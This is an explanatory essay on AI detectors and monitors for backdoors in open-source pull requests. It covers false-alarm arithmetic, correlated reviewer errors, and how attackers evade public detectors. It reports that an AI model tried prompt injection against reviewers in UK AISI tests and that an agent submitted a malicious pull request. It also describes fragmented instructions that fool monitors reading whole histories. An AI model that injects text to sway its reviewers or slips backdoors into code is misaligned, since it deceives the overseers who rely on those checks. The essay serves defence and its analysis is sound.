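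Jia Tan's conduct over two years is the hardest kind of evidence to use, because each step had an innocent explanation and only the pattern was suspicious. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, tested whether AI monitors can detect attacks spread over many sessions with an agent. One monitor judged each session separately, and another read the full record in order. Both detected only about half as many attacks in a set with more innocent wording, which included 12 attacks that no single session would reveal.

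Unsurprisingly, the monitor that read one session at a time struggled. The other monitor had all the evidence, and the record fit well within the model's context window, but it still missed the connections. A third monitor, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments, held up on both sets.

The study had only 54 scenarios in each set, and all its monitors were based on Claude models. It also used messages to agents rather than commits, so it doesn't show how well a monitor would have judged Jia Tan. But it suggests that giving an AI model a contributor's whole history might not be enough. A short list of odd events, such as the change that sent Google's bug reports on xz to Jia Tan, might work better. Honest maintainers cause odd events too, though, and volunteers may not want to help a project that keeps a file of suspicions about them.

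### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose projects receive 100,000 pull requests, 10 of them malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any rare event.

The detector catches 9 of the 10 malicious pull requests. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, or about 1,000. A maintainer who investigates an alarm therefore has less than a 1% chance of finding anything malicious, even though the detector classifies about 99% of pull requests correctly. If the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, there would be about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be real.

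| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 10 | 47% |

It looks even worse to a single project. One that receives 1,000 pull requests a year would get about 10 false alarms a year and, on average, one malicious pull request every ten years. By the time a real attack came, its maintainers would probably have seen about a hundred false alarms and would have good reason to ignore the next alarm. With the better detector, they would see about one false alarm in ten years.

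Maintainers should therefore ask about a detector's false-alarm rate before they ask how much it catches. Raising the detection rate in this example from 90% to 100% would catch one more malicious pull request but leave all 1,000 false alarms. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001% for practical malware detection, but they found a rate of 28% across the models they tested. If a detector did as well on pull requests as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on Quesma's compiled programs, it would catch about 5 of the 10 malicious ones and raise about 17,000 false alarms.

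The same detector becomes much more useful if a project uses it only on the riskiest changes. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 pull requests touch build scripts or add files that people can't read, and all 10 malicious ones are among them. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector would raise about 10 false alarms instead of 1,000. Attackers would eventually learn to avoid those kinds of changes, but avoiding them would make their work harder. The xz attacker, for example, needed both an altered build script and unreadable test files.

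It also helps if responding to an alarm causes little disruption. If every alarm blocks a contributor or takes hours to investigate, even a few false ones are too many. A project could instead ask for the program that generated a test file, or have a second person read the change, which honest contributors could usually accept.

Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms at GitHub's scale. GitHub's figures imply up to about 270 million pull requests in September 2026. A detector with a 0.01% false-alarm rate that checked all of them would have raised up to about 27,000 false alarms that month.

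### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Checking every alarm with a second detector seems like an easy way to reduce false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless pull requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only 0.01% of them. Requiring both to agree would lower the detection rate from 90% to 81%, a small loss for removing 99% of the false alarms.

But two AI models' mistakes are often related. Many models learn from similar public text and may find the same harmless code suspicious, so a second model would remove fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests. Both models may also dismiss a real backdoor for the same bad reason, such as Claude Opus 4.6's assumption that dnsmasq was running an ordinary command.

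Agents are probably most likely to miss a backdoor when the same model writes and reviews the code. In tests by Sun and colleagues, agents reviewing their own vulnerable code missed the specific flaw about 30% of the time. A model from another company might do better, although models from different companies copied insecure code in the same study. A different kind of check, such as rebuilding the software and comparing the results, is more likely to catch what an AI reviewer misses.

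### Text written for the reviewer

An attacker can also use comments or documents in a pull request to tell the AI reviewer that the code is safe, and a reviewer vulnerable to prompt injection may believe it. Mythos 5 tried this in several of UK AISI's tests. Azarafrooz describes a subtler form, in which pieces of text that are harmless on their own become an instruction when a monitor reads them together. A monitor that reads everything is more exposed to this than one that sees a single session.

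Such text might also give the attacker away. Developers have little reason to tell an AI reviewer what to conclude about ordinary code, so a separate check could look for such text and ask a person to read the change. The check would need an exception for the instruction files that many projects keep for their own agents. If the reviewing agent can't merge code or publish releases, and a person still reads the code, a successful prompt injection leads only to a wrong opinion. The bystander who exposed an agent's malicious pull request in July did so by opening the code in an isolated environment, so the agent's reassurances made no difference.

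### Attackers can use the same detector

An attacker can test a backdoor against any publicly available detector before submitting it, and a state agency patient enough to spend months inside SolarWinds surely would. Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to adapt their malware until public models no longer detect it. The published detection rates don't account for this, because the people who wrote the test backdoors weren't trying to get past a particular model. A detector that catches 90% of ordinary attempts might therefore miss nearly all attempts by attackers who test against it first.

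Grabowski and colleagues recommend private models that attackers can't test against. Large companies could afford them, but most volunteer projects couldn't. AI companies can also give defenders better access than the public gets. Anthropic already has a programme that offers vetted security teams its models with fewer restrictions. The advantage may not last, because attackers can download other models and run them without restrictions.

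Defenders can also use information that the attacker doesn't have. An outsider who writes a pull request can't easily see what a project's build machine records or how the program behaves on other people's servers. The attacker also can't test against models that don't exist yet. A backdoor in a repository has to escape every later scan as well as the first, so projects should scan old code again whenever a much better model comes out. Rescanning won't help users who have already been attacked through the backdoor, but it could shorten the time a patient attacker has to use it.
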